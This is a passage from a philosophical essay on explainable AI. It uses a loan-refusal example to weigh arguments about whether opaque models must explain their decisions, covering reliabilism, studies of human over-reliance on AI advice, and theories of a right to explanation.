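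In *Explanation needs and ethical demands*, Alpsancar, Buhl and colleagues (2024) also treat explainability as a means. They question the claim that only explainable AI is good AI, because explanations aren't useful or appropriate in every situation, and they call for closer study of whether explanations serve their presumed purposes. Paderborn University's *Ethics and Normativity of Explainable AI* sorts these purposes into functional, economic, epistemic and ethical-political ones. For a lender, they might include repairing the model, reassuring customers, learning about borrowers and letting applicants object. An explanation that serves one purpose may be useless for another.

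### The argument that explanations are dispensable

The argument against requiring explanations has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Explanations matter because they help people make correct and fair decisions.
2. People can test whether a model's decisions are correct and fair without explaining them.
3. Some opaque models are more accurate than any model people can explain, and a less accurate model makes more harmful mistakes.
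4. Requiring explanations would therefore sometimes cause harm without any benefit to make up for it.

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended an argument of this kind for medicine. According to Buijsman's *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (2023), London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also harmed patients with treatments that a convincing but false theory supported. London therefore thinks that "careful empirical validation" matters more than explanation (quoted in *Putting explainable AI in context*). If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because doctors can understand it, some patients may go undiagnosed.

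Buijsman replies that a diagnostic model is more like the doctor than the aspirin. A doctor who doesn't know how aspirin works can still say why this patient should take it, for instance because it helped people with similar symptoms. The objection to the analogy is fair, but it doesn't show that patients would do worse if an accurate model gave no reasons.

Accuracy is harder to establish in lending than in a drug trial. A trial follows both the patients who get the drug and those who don't, whereas a lender learns whether the people it approved repay but not whether those it refused would have. Its records could therefore make a model look accurate even if the model wrongly refuses many people. The lender could check by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, but this would cost money.

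Validation also has to match how the model will be used. The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk correctly predicted how they fared with the care they usually received. But if a hospital had used it to decide who needed that care, some of them could have died. A doctor who saw the rule would have noticed this danger, which a test on past records wouldn't have exposed.

The third premise is also open to question. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) cites four studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. But the argument requires only that the opaque model be better in some cases.

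### Reliability in place of reasons

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that doctors can be justified in believing a model they don't understand. They draw on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can give reasons. Under computational reliabilism, their version for software, a doctor may trust a recommended chemotherapy dose because the model gives trustworthy results most of the time.

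A good test score isn't the only evidence of reliability. Durán and Jongsma list four indicators:

- Developers have compared the model's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis shows that the results aren't an artefact of how the developers built the model.
- The methods behind the model have a record of successful use.
- Experts in the field endorse it.

Buijsman illustrates the last of these with a model that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces. The model might do well on a technical test, but it would not count as reliable, because experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality.

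Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation methods only move the problem of opacity. If LIME produces a weighted sum for a loan refusal, the loan officer needs a reason to believe that the sum matches the model, and a second tool that explained LIME's output would need the same support. Buijsman answers that this regress can stop, because some explanations clearly describe part of the model's behaviour correctly. Anyone who can run the loan model can check the counterfactual about low debt by changing the debt entry and looking at the decision. Buijsman's answer seems right, and Durán and Jongsma accept that transparency can contribute to the evidence of reliability.

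They also argue that a reliable result doesn't settle what to do. Suppose a model reliably predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects, and both groups could say they put safety first. A reliable estimate that 45% of similar applicants repay doesn't determine how much risk a lender should accept.

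Overall reliability also doesn't establish that a particular result is right. *From understanding to justifying*, which applies computational reliabilism to forensic evidence, accepts occasional misclassifications as long as the algorithm is reliable overall. A refused applicant wants to know whether their refusal is one of those errors. Software can flag unusual applications, but Buijsman objects that a flag doesn't show which of them the model handled sensibly. For example, the software might flag a beekeeper's irregular income as rare without showing whether the model had treated one good summer's earnings as a permanent salary.

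Reliability also doesn't always carry over from one place to another. Durán and Jongsma note that IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at hospitals in New York and Copenhagen. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote considers opacity in medical models a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that they work in new settings or that doctors make good decisions with them.

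### Testing for bias and settling disagreements

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that explainability is a means to other ends and that people should look for the best way to reach each one. She doubts that explanations are the best way, partly because an account of what caused an output need not justify it (summarised in Pedeferri 2021, *Against Interpretability*).

Krishnan's strongest example is discrimination. Auditors can compare a model's outcomes across groups and look for bias in its training data without understanding how it reaches its decisions. The loan model supports this argument. Comparing approval rates reveals the gap between an ethnic group that mostly lives in postcode P and one that mostly doesn't, which no explanation of a single refusal can reveal.

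Buijsman largely accepts this, but adds that explanations might still catch cases that statistical tests miss. It also matters who does the testing. A lender or regulator may be able to manage without explanations because it has better tests available, but those tests help an applicant only if the lender or regulator runs them.

Krishnan also considers how to combine a model's output with human judgement. Suppose a loan officer working alone would judge 70 of 100 applicants correctly and the model 80, and that their mistakes are independent. Both would be right in 56 cases and both wrong in 6. Only the model would be right in 24, and only the officer in 14. When they agree, they are right in 56 of 62 cases, or 90%.

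That confidence depends on what information the officer and the model each use. If the officer would also make all 20 of the model's mistakes, the two would agree about 90 applicants but be right about only 70 of them, or 78%. Krishnan argues that people can test a model to find out which features it tracks, without following its calculations.

On these figures, the model is right in 24 of the 38 cases where it and the officer disagree. Following it every time would mean accepting 14 mistakes that the officer would have avoided. To do better, the officer needs some way to recognise those 14 cases. Buijsman points out that people who disagree normally ask for each other's reasons.

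### Which decisions need an explanation

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, distinguishes between finding an explanation useful and being obliged to give one. Garry Kasparov might like to know why a program chose a chess move, but it isn't wrong to use the program without an explanation. Robbins argues that certain decisions require an explanation, whoever makes them. His daughter has to explain herself if she hits her brother, but not if she starts dancing. Similarly, an explanation is needed for refusing a loan, but not for blocking a suspicious card payment until the customer confirms it.

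Robbins also gives the example of software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and detected cases 30 seconds faster on average. He thinks that demanding explanations would needlessly keep it out of use. But he admits in a footnote that operators might come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the software reports one. They could then miss cases they would otherwise have caught.

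Robbins argues that when a decision needs an explanation, such as a loan refusal, the explanation is useful only to someone who knows which reasons are acceptable. But someone who knows that could write the acceptable reasons into an ordinary program, so machine learning would be unnecessary. He concludes that nobody should use machine learning for decisions that need an explanation. Under London's argument, by contrast, an opaque model would be acceptable for a high-stakes decision if it were accurate enough.

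Buijsman objects that people can often recognise good reasons without being able to write down a rule. They can tell whether somebody drives well or has correctly identified a cat, but nobody has written a complete set of instructions for either. The objection also applies to lending, since a lender may know that income and debt are acceptable reasons and a postcode is not, but still need data to find out how much weight to give income and debt.

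In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) asks when local post-hoc explanations help the person using a model. If a model classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy can show whether it is right, so the doctor doesn't need an explanation. No comparable test can show that an applicant is the best candidate for a job. An explanation would be most valuable there, but Robbins thinks that LIME and SHAP can't provide it, because users can't tell whether the explanation describes the model correctly. He compares these users to someone who has to judge a translation from German without knowing any German.

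The decisions people most want to question often prevent anyone from finding out whether they were right. A biopsy can check a diagnosis, but a doctor who trusts the model won't order one for a mole the model classifies as harmless, so a missed cancer may go unnoticed until it has spread. Similarly, only approved loan applicants get the chance to show whether they repay.

An employer's staff can confirm a counterfactual about an applicant's sex by running the model again, and doing so may stop them from acting on a discriminatory output. Robbins therefore goes too far in concluding that post-hoc explanations have no ethical value, though he accepts that they can suggest hypotheses for researchers to test. His argument is stronger against attributions offered to people who can't check them.

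### What people do with an accurate model

The critics' argument concerns the accuracy of models, but in high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* points out that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate opaque one. If they ignore the opaque one, its accuracy won't help patients. Buijsman centres his reply on this point, arguing that people who care only about outcomes should judge the model and its users together.

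The figures for the loan officer show how much depends on the user. Let $h$ be the person's accuracy alone, $b$ the share of cases in which only the model is right, and $c$ the share in which only the person is right. If the person switches to the model's answer in a fraction $s_b$ of the first group and $s_c$ of the second, and never changes an answer the model agrees with, the final accuracy is

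$$h + b\,s_b - c\,s_c$$

With the model's accuracy fixed at 80%, the result can be better than the model or worse than the officer alone.

| How the officer handles disagreement | Switches when the model is right (of 24) | Switches when the model is wrong (of 14) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Switches half the time, at random | 12 | 7 | 75 |
| Always follows the model | 24 | 14 | 80 |
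| Usually recognises who is right | 18 | 4 | 84 |
| Usually misjudges who is right | 4 | 10 | 64 |

Buijsman cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023) in which help from an AI system did not improve people's decisions. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, saw the answer of a system that was 86% accurate, and could then change their own. They were paid extra for each correct answer. They were right 55.5% of the time without the system's help and 53.9% with it. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

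Participants' reluctance to change their answers, to which Buijsman attributes the poor result, can't fully explain it. If they had switched to the system's answer in a random 28% of disagreements, and the system was right 86% of the time, their accuracy would have risen to about 64%. Either they tended to switch in the wrong cases or the system was less accurate on the reviews they saw.

People can also rely on a model too much. Dell'Acqua (2022) asked 181 professional recruiters to evaluate 44 job candidates with a model's help. Recruiters with an 85% accurate model did worse overall, spent less time on the task and clicked less than those with a 75% accurate model. More experienced recruiters did better with the weaker model but worse with the stronger one, because they tended to judge for themselves. Independent judgement therefore helps only if the recruiter can tell when the model is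 wrong.

Telling people how accurate a model is doesn't solve this. Yin and colleagues (2019) found that participants agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% when told it was 60% accurate. Experience with the model had a somewhat larger effect. Agreement settled at around 75% among participants who had seen the model get 55% of cases right, and at 85–90% among those who had seen it get all of them right. In a study by He and colleagues (2023), the model's accuracy had no statistically detectable effect on the participants' accuracy.

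Over-reliance can also harm people other than the decision-maker. Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) found that participants making risky financial decisions in a game followed an AI's advice even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment. This often led to worse results for them and sometimes for third parties. A loan officer who defers to a mistaken model can similarly harm the applicant.

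In a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, using GPT-4 improved individual performance by 40% on product innovation but worsened it by 23% on business problems for which the model lacked context. Performance on the business problems fell by 29% among consultants who had received brief training in using GPT-4 and by 16% among those who had not. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, so these percentages are a poor guide to what AI can do today, but users of a better model could also fail to recognise its weak spots, as these consultants did.

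These results all show that people find it hard to rely on a model appropriately. They don't show that explanations would help, since none of them compares people who got an explanation with people who didn't.

### Experiments that change the explanation

Studies that do compare explanations provide little support for local methods. Buijsman cites four, published between 2020 and 2023, including one on medical prescribing, in which participants saw feature attributions or counterfactuals beside a model's outputs. The explanations made little or no difference to how participants relied on the model or how well they performed. Researchers also found that participants became no better at predicting what the model would do with new inputs.

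Training in the subject doesn't seem to solve the problem. Robbins describes a 2024 study by Moreira Cunha and Barbosa, whose participants had advanced knowledge of mathematics and machine learning. Those who received SHAP explanations for a classification task found them confusing and did no better than those who received none.

Buijsman infers that these methods fail to make models understandable, so the experiments tell us little about what real understanding would achieve. That is plausible, but it defends explanation in general while weakening the case for the methods lenders have. If SHAP values don't help people understand a model, the possible benefits of understanding are no reason to require SHAP values. The failure isn't universal, however. In the experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, students who saw an anchor predicted the income model's outputs well, partly because they knew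 when to say "I don't know".

Explanations have worked better when researchers designed them to make the answer easier to check. Buijsman cites two such studies, by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) and de Jong and colleagues (2025), in which over-reliance fell and overall performance improved.

Spatola (2024) gave participants reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that supplied either the answer alone or the answer with an explanation. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, which improved their performance at first. When the chatbot later made more mistakes, they kept relying on it just as much. The more they had relied on it while it was accurate, the worse they did overall. Explanations seem to have kept people more alert, which helps if the model may deteriorate but can hurt their performance if it stays accurate.

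Someone solving a puzzle can check each step of an explanation. Likewise, the students who saw that a classifier relied on snow could tell that snow does not make an animal a wolf. A loan officer who sees −7/24 for high debt can't make a comparable check, because the figure doesn't show whether this applicant would repay. The officer might still notice that the debt on file is wrong or that the model used a postcode it shouldn't have. Local explanations are therefore more likely to help lenders catch such errors than to improve their judgement of who will repay.

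Explanations can also change how much people trust a model without improving their decisions. According to *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a review of research and clinical practice, explanations may raise, lower or not affect clinicians' trust, depending on how clinicians see and interpret them. If an explanation only makes a model more persuasive, the loan officer will follow the model more often both when it is right and when it is wrong. This raises accuracy only if the extra correct decisions outnumber the extra mistakes. To do better than the model, the officer has to be able to tell when it is wrong.

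### Correcting mistakes later

Buijsman adds that explanations could improve decisions over time by helping people correct mistakes. An applicant may accept every fact in the file and still think the model drew the wrong conclusion from them. To argue against that conclusion, the applicant has to know how the model reached it, which neither the model's accuracy nor a copy of the file shows.

Developers can sometimes diagnose mistakes from the outputs alone. When Tesla's driving software took the full moon for an orange traffic light, the similar shape and colour made the cause easy to guess. An explanation would make subtler mistakes easier to diagnose, but Buijsman concedes that it may not make them easier to fix. Developers can often do little besides retrain the model on different data. Methods that identify the parts of a neural network responsible for an output may allow more precise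 repairs, though changing those parts can have unexpected effects elsewhere.

Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque model still leads to better results, even though people rely on it poorly and have difficulty correcting it, there is no outcome-based reason to prefer a less accurate but explainable process. He proposes giving AI a role in which people can explain the final decision without referring to the model. His reply to critics therefore shows that an accurate model doesn't guarantee good decisions, but it doesn't establish a general requirement to explain the model's outputs.

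### Who can answer for the decision

Responsibility might be a stronger reason to require explanations. Brand, a researcher in AI ethics at Télécom Paris, argues that people keep meaningful control over AI only if they can justify what they do with its output, and that explanations make this possible. He considers explainability a necessary means, required because of what it achieves.

Baum and colleagues (2022) argue that an overseer needs reasons for a decision in order to be answerable for it. Suppose an applicant asks a loan officer why the lender refused them. "The model is usually right" is a reason to use the model, but it applies equally to every applicant, so an officer who can say only this can't answer for the individual refusal.

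Durán and Jongsma reject the claim that doctors can't be responsible for results they can't explain. Doctors use MRI scanners without fully understanding how they work, and are still responsible for how they use them. The comparison supports holding a doctor responsible for choosing a reliable model and recognising its known limits. It is less convincing when a model recommends the decision itself. An MRI scan is evidence for a doctor to interpret, but a loan officer who receives a recommendation may have no grounds of their own for accepting or rejecting it.

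The officer's answer to the applicant then depends on which explanation the officer receives. If it mentions only the debt, the officer will sincerely say that debt was the reason, without knowing that an address in P would have reversed the decision. The officer would be vouching for a refusal without knowing its most questionable ground. So the argument from responsibility supports explanations that include the grounds someone might object to, but a local method isn't guaranteed to provide one.

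Lima and colleagues (2022) warn that explanations may shift blame to the machine or to people who have no control over it. Telling an applicant "The model refused you because of your debt" suggests that the model made the decision, although managers chose to use it and set its threshold. It can also make the refusal seem like the applicant's fault. A lender that shows its loan officers an explanation for every case may later blame them for missing a mistake, even if they had two minutes per file and no authority to overrule the model.

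*Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* reports that professional and legal responsibility remains partly unresolved when an AI-assisted diagnosis harms a patient. An explanation can give a doctor or loan officer a reason to overrule the model, but blaming them for not doing so is fair only if they also had the time to check the case and the power to change the decision.

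## Explainability as something owed to people

An argument from outcomes can't show that a lender should give every refused applicant an explanation, because an accurate model and a good auditor might serve applicants just as well. Some philosophers argue that applicants are entitled to an explanation anyway. They disagree about why, and the reason affects what kind of explanation the lender has to give.

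### The interest in informed self-advocacy

In 2009 Washington, D.C. set out to improve its schools by scoring teachers with a model called IMPACT and using the scores to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex, and the company that built it kept the details secret. Teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain.

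Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people in this position have a moral right to an explanation. A right, on this account, limits what decision-makers are free to do, and it has to meet three conditions:

1. It protects an important and widely shared interest that is under threat.
2. It protects that interest better than the alternatives would.
3. Its costs are tolerable, meaning that nobody affected could reasonably reject it.

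The interest in question is "informed self-advocacy", which Vredenburgh divides into three abilities.

| Ability | What the person does | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Has a say in what the rules are | The rule and the main reasons for it |
| Agency | Plans ahead to meet the rules | The rule, and what generally causes the outcome it rewards |
| Accountability | Gets mistakes and unfairness corrected | The rule, and why it was right to apply it this way |

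A teacher who doesn't know how IMPACT works can't object to a bad criterion, change her teaching to meet a good one, or show that her score is wrong.

This matters most in institutions where some people have authority over others and nobody can realistically opt out. Courts coerce people, while employers and lenders control things that most people need. Punishment is legitimate only if people had the chance to obey the law, and competition for jobs is fair only if the candidates are about equally able to find out how to qualify. Opacity threatens both, whether it comes from software or from officials. Vredenburgh opens with an example that involves no algorithm, Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who is executed without ever learning the charge.

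### Rules and reasons instead of feature scores

Vredenburgh argues that decision-makers owe people two kinds of explanation. A rule-based normative explanation states the rule and the main reasons in its favour. A rule-based causal explanation combines the rule with facts about what generally causes an outcome in a population, such as what makes borrowers repay their loans. Vredenburgh explicitly distinguishes these facts from counterfactuals that link a model's inputs to its outputs.

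In the loan example, the lender would have to tell the applicant its whole rule, why it thinks an address in P makes up for high debt, and whether paying off debts makes people more likely to repay a new loan. The applicant's SHAP values include none of this. "With low debt, you would have got the loan" does tell the applicant what to do, but it leaves out most of the rule and all of the reasons.

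One objection is that people can defend themselves with evidence alone. Kyle Behm, the job applicant whom employers rejected over personality tests, never received an explanation, but a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father used this to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies that Behm's father was a retired lawyer, and that most people with the same evidence would not have complained. Someone who learns that an employer rejected them over their credit score probably doesn't know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign. They need to know the employer's reason before they can argue against it.

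The third condition, tolerable cost, raises a dilemma. A detailed explanation is too hard for most people to use, a simple one may leave out what matters, and tailoring explanations to each person would cost decision-makers too much. Vredenburgh proposes a plain description of the rules, with free expert help for people applying it to their own case.

An Australian welfare scheme shows that knowing the general rule behind a decision can be enough to correct a mistake. The scheme's software looked for overpaid claimants by assuming that people earned their yearly income evenly across the year. Many claimants had seasonal or irregular work, so the software sent them mistaken debt notices. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct these mistakes without a detailed account of their own notice. Free experts would also help, because they see many cases and can notice patterns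 that a single claimant cannot.

Vredenburgh is less convincing in claiming that explaining complex models is possible and cheap. The claim relies on techniques that build a simpler model with explicit rules, but a simple rule can match most of the loan model's decisions and still hide its use of the postcode. Vredenburgh recognises the danger of such misleading "pseudo-explanations", and answers that the right to explanation forbids opaque procedures that prevent people from learning how to meet the rules when the stakes are high and a decision imposes harms or concerns something people are entitled to. Since Vredenburgh treats credit as an entitlement, this would probably rule out a credit model that nobody can summarise accurately.

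### Objections to the right

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases people have no such right. They consider a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on public reason (the idea that those in power must justify themselves in terms citizens can accept), and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system. They conclude that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what people want from it. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions in other areas of policy.

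The complaint about singling out automated decisions doesn't affect the right Vredenburgh defends, which applies equally to human bureaucracies. The claim that explanations are superfluous is a stronger objection. A regulator that submitted pairs of loan files differing only in postcode would discover the lender's questionable rule without explaining anything to applicants. Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right. But rarity alone doesn't seem decisive. A right to appeal also helps only the minority who receive wrong decisions, and everyone needs it because nobody knows in advance who they will be.

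Cordasco and Véliz (2026) question whether the interest in self-advocacy can support a general right. They argue that an explanation serves that interest only if it is reliable (it tracks the truth) and verifiable (someone else can check it). Both requirements conflict with accuracy when decision-makers have to discover their criteria instead of setting them in advance. A driving examiner can state beforehand what counts as a pass, but an employer filling a new kind of job may learn what matters only by comparing candidates. If every choice had to follow criteria that outsiders could check, the employer would have to ignore some of that knowledge. Cordasco and Véliz see the same trade-off in human decisions and in AI. They accept that legality, fairness or trust may still require a full explanation in some settings.

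Lenders also discover their criteria from data on who repays. But if simple models predict about as well on such data, as Rudin argues, using a rule that people can check would lose little accuracy. Vredenburgh's argument would still hold despite a small loss, because it requires only that the loss be tolerable. The objection is stronger for IMPACT, because it is much harder to say what makes a good teacher than whether a borrower has repaid.

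Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees that there are good reasons to want explanations but doubts that these reasons amount to a right. Suppose a lender tells a mortgage applicant that her short loan history decided the outcome. To judge whether that criterion is fair, she still needs to know whether loan history matters as a sign of responsible borrowing or only because it correlates with wealth.

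Taylor argues that a machine has no reasons to give. Asking for reasons treats the decision-maker as a rational being, so asking an automated system for them is like asking a cloud why it rained. The company behind the system may have reasons, but it often keeps them secret. Taylor adds that even the deciding factors may be impossible to extract from some opaque models, and that a right to explanation would require far more openness than anyone ever required of bank managers. The alternative is to judge automated decisions by their outcomes, though Taylor admits it is unclear how well this would protect people's autonomy.

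This is a good objection to presenting SHAP values as the model's reasons, but a weaker objection to a right that people hold against the lender. The lender may not know why its learning algorithm gave weight to the postcode, but it can explain why it let the algorithm use postcodes.

### The same right for human and machine decisions

Jongepier and Keymolen (2022), in *Explanation and agency*, point out that it is never strictly true that "computer says no", because people choose the data and the threshold and decide to let the system decide. Jongepier and Keymolen therefore reject the view that people have a right to an explanation because a machine made the decision. If an overworked doctor phones to say that you need heart surgery and gives no reason, you have as much cause to complain as if software had sent the message. But most people are happy to let software choose their next song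 without an explanation.

On their account, the right protects "deliberative agency", a person's ability to form judgements and act on plans for reasons of their own. Deliberative agency requires knowledge, but people don't have a right to all the knowledge that would help them. The missing knowledge must matter to something central in the person's life, and some person or institution must be responsible for providing it. Not knowing that a roundabout is closed is too trivial, and nobody is to blame for what physicists don't yet know about the Higgs particle. Not knowing why a mortgage was refused would usually meet both conditions.

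Jongepier and Keymolen compare a missing explanation to a lie. A borrower who lies about intending to repay gets the lender to agree to a loan, when the lender would never have agreed to a gift. The lender therefore has no real choice about giving the money away. Similarly, a patient who asks why a doctor recommends surgery and gets no answer, or a purely technical one, can't make a real choice about whether to go ahead.

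They also distinguish two meanings of "why": "how come?", which asks for causes, and "what for?", which asks for reasons. An employee who asks why her boss fired her doesn't want an account of the boss's brain activity. LIME and SHAP identify causes at best, so even when they are accurate, they don't provide what this right requires.

If people have the same right against humans and machines, it may seem unfair to demand more from machines. Zerilli and colleagues (2019), whose argument Metikoš and van Domselaar discuss, accuse critics of post-hoc explanations of applying a double standard. A judge's upbringing or mood may influence a verdict without appearing in the written judgment, yet the parties still argue about the stated reasons. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that an explanation that approximates part of a model should be good enough too.

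Taylor reports that the philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh accept the double standard, arguing that automated systems should be more transparent than people. One reason to agree with them is that a faulty model repeats its mistake wherever courts use it, so the mistake reaches beyond the cases that a single judge would hear.

Another reply is that people often hold themselves to the reasons they give. A loan officer who tells an applicant that the lender refuses people with high debt may feel bound to refuse the next applicant with high debt, even one who lives in P. The loan model will approve that applicant regardless of the LIME explanation for the earlier refusal. The officer's stated reason can thus be a better guide to the officer's next decision than a LIME explanation is to the model's.

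The comparison with judges also overlooks that a judge has to give reasons that support the verdict in law, and that a higher court can overturn the verdict if they don't. A coefficient of 1 for low debt isn't meant to show that the refusal was right. The double-standard argument shows that people can reasonably accept less than a full causal account of a decision, but a feature score doesn't give them the justification they accept from judges.

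### Theories of fair procedure

All these arguments concern what people can do with an explanation. In *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, Colaner (2022) argues that explanations are also valuable in themselves, because systems that nobody can explain can be dehumanising. Colaner gives three independent arguments, which are roughly that people lose something when they can't take part in decisions about themselves (participation), can't understand their situation (knowledge) or can't fulfil their potential (actualization).

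If any of these arguments works, a refused applicant who gets no explanation loses something, even if the refusal was correct and nothing could change it. But that loss alone doesn't give the lender a duty to explain, since the lender may have to weigh it against the benefits of a more accurate model. Karlan and Kugelberg could accept everything Colaner says about the value of explanations and still deny that there is a right to them.

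Theories of procedural justice, which ask what makes a procedure fair, come closer to establishing a duty. Metikoš and van Domselaar apply several of them to courts where AI assists the judge. Two value procedures for their results:

- Utilitarians want to keep the combined cost of wrong decisions and of the procedure itself as low as possible. In the version that Metikoš and van Domselaar discuss, an explanation is worth providing only if it prevents enough errors to pay for itself, so a minor traffic case might not merit one.
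- Ronald Dworkin held that people have a right to win if the law is on their side, even if society as a whole would lose by it. They need an explanation to the extent that it helps the court reach the correct decision, although they have no right to the most accurate procedure possible.

Dignitarian theories hold that a court must treat people as rational agents, not as objects, and that people should therefore be able to answer the case against them, whether or not this changes the verdict. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, take a similar view of government agencies. They argue that giving adequate reasons is part of respecting people's agency, and that decisions based on inscrutable predictions fall short of this. They also worry that these predictions will gradually reduce the part of public life that humans can explain.

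Critics often argue that dignity is too vague to determine what an explanation should contain. They also accuse this approach of "procedural fetishism". An explanation that changes nothing takes time and money, and it may make a bad system look legitimate.

Relational theories start from the idea that people's sense of their own worth depends on how others, including public institutions, treat them. They draw on research showing that people care about fair treatment separately from whether they win. On this view, a fair procedure is impartial, trustworthy and respectful, and gives people a "voice", meaning that the authorities listen attentively even when nothing the person says could change the outcome.

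In these theories, the person receiving an explanation may be poor, short of time or unused to computers, whereas dignitarians tend to imagine someone who can argue their case. The explanation therefore has to make sense to that particular person. Metikoš and van Domselaar give the example of someone who wants to know how a system applied the benefit rules to them. Telling them how a language model breaks text into tokens would not answer their question, and might suggest that nobody wants their opinion. The weakness of this approach is that an institution can make people feel respected without treating them well.

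### Justifying a model that nobody can explain

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, think that people who ask for explanations usually need a justification instead. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In one of their examples, John gives blood because he wants to know whether he has a contagious disease and expects the blood service to test for it. This motivating reason doesn't justify giving blood, because his doctor could test him without putting anyone else at risk.

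According to Babic and colleagues, LIME and SHAP are supposed to give motivating reasons but only approximate the model. They don't give normative reasons either, because the calculation leaves out moral considerations. Babic and colleagues therefore want decision-makers to provide justifications. They consider a model justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical case for the way its use distributes expected benefits and harms. If it is also reliable, people can trust it even if nobody can explain it. They compare this to an appeals court, which checks whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound without trying to find out what actually motivated the judge.

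Babic and colleagues illustrate this with a queue for kidney transplants. The first 50 places go to white patients aged 51 to 60 in poor health, and the next 50 to Black patients aged 21 to 30 in good health. Tom, a Black patient, is 57th. A list of the features that lowered his rank wouldn't answer his complaint. He needs a moral argument, which might consider how urgently each patient needs a kidney, how likely the operation is to succeed and how long the patient would live afterwards, while giving no weight to race. They find it hard to see how anyone could justify his place, unless perhaps a fair lottery had produced the order. They think people should construct such arguments themselves, because data about what most people believe can't settle what is right.

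This makes clear what SHAP values leave out, but the actual basis of a decision still matters. Babic and colleagues describe another organ queue, which is fully transparent and fair except that driving a red sports car reduces a patient's chances by a tenth. They use it to show that understanding a rule can destroy trust in it. But someone who looked only at the overall pattern of transplants might never notice the rule about sports cars. They also concede that an appeals court would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe, however good the written reasons were. Similarly, a lender that deliberately uses postcodes to exclude an ethnic group acts wrongly even if it could have found a respectable reason to refuse the same people.

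In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk wants governments to justify whole systems to the public, partly because explanations of individual decisions can increase the state's power over people. Suppose a child-protection system told parents that they could keep their child if they moved house or got mental health treatment. The parents would have little choice but to comply, and no way to question the advice. Disclosing the model's technical details wouldn't free them from this dependence, because they would need experts to interpret the details, and those experts often come from the companies that build such systems.

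Pamuk argues that officials should instead defend what a system is for, what it optimises, how well its developers trained it to do so, and whom it benefits or harms. That would let citizens reject a bad system, which an explanation of one decision can't do. It would help a single applicant less, since a sound public case for the loan model wouldn't reveal a mistake in that applicant's file.

### Whether a plausible but unfaithful explanation is enough

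Suppose the lender's software, though not designed to deceive, produces this explanation of the loan refusal: "Your high debt was the only reason, and your address made no difference." The applicant would find this plausible, and paying off the debt would indeed get them the loan. But the explanation is false, because an address in P would also have reversed the refusal.

| Theory | Would this explanation be enough? |
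|---|---|
| Self-advocacy (Vredenburgh) | No. The applicant can't challenge a postcode rule they don't know about. |
| Deliberative agency (Jongepier and Keymolen) | No. The applicant would be making plans on the basis of a false reason. |
| Utilitarian | No, because it doesn't help anyone find errors. But the lender might not owe any explanation. |
| Dworkin | No. It could hide the very error that made the decision wrong. |
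| Purely dignitarian | Possibly. It gives the applicant a reason to discuss and dispute. |
| Purely relational | Possibly, if the applicant feels heard and respected. |
| Justifiability (Babic and colleagues) | No. It doesn't defend the refusal, and a faithful local explanation wouldn't either. |

Most of these theories rule out the explanation because its value depends on what people can do with it, and the applicant can't object to the use of the postcode while believing it played no part. Vredenburgh calls false explanations useless or harmful for this reason, and Cordasco and Véliz require any explanation that serves self-advocacy to be true. Colaner's argument from knowledge would presumably also rule the explanation out, since it would leave the applicant with a false belief.

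Purely dignitarian and relational theories can accept an explanation that doesn't fully match how the model works, because they value participation and respectful treatment, and neither obviously depends on the model's workings. Metikoš and van Domselaar note that a dignitarian still wouldn't let a court invent a reason, because the explanation has to be an honest approximation.

Metikoš and van Domselaar prefer a relational theory but reject this conclusion. If a profiling system discriminated by ethnicity but everyone received a friendly explanation describing it as unbiased, people would feel fairly treated while the injustice continued. They argue that treating people as equals includes giving them an effective chance to correct mistakes, so explanations must be specific to the case and faithful to the model. They would accept some loss of accuracy for this, and suggest that people who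 can contest a system effectively may help make its decisions more accurate.

An unfaithful explanation also undermines the voice that relational theories value. Even if the lender listened carefully, the applicant would talk about the debt and have no reason to mention the postcode.

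## Models whose decision rule can be read

If a lender uses a readable decision rule, an applicant who asks about a refusal can look at the rule itself. Rudin argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use readable models instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact. Whether that is good advice depends largely on how many more mistakes the readable models make.

### Rudin's argument

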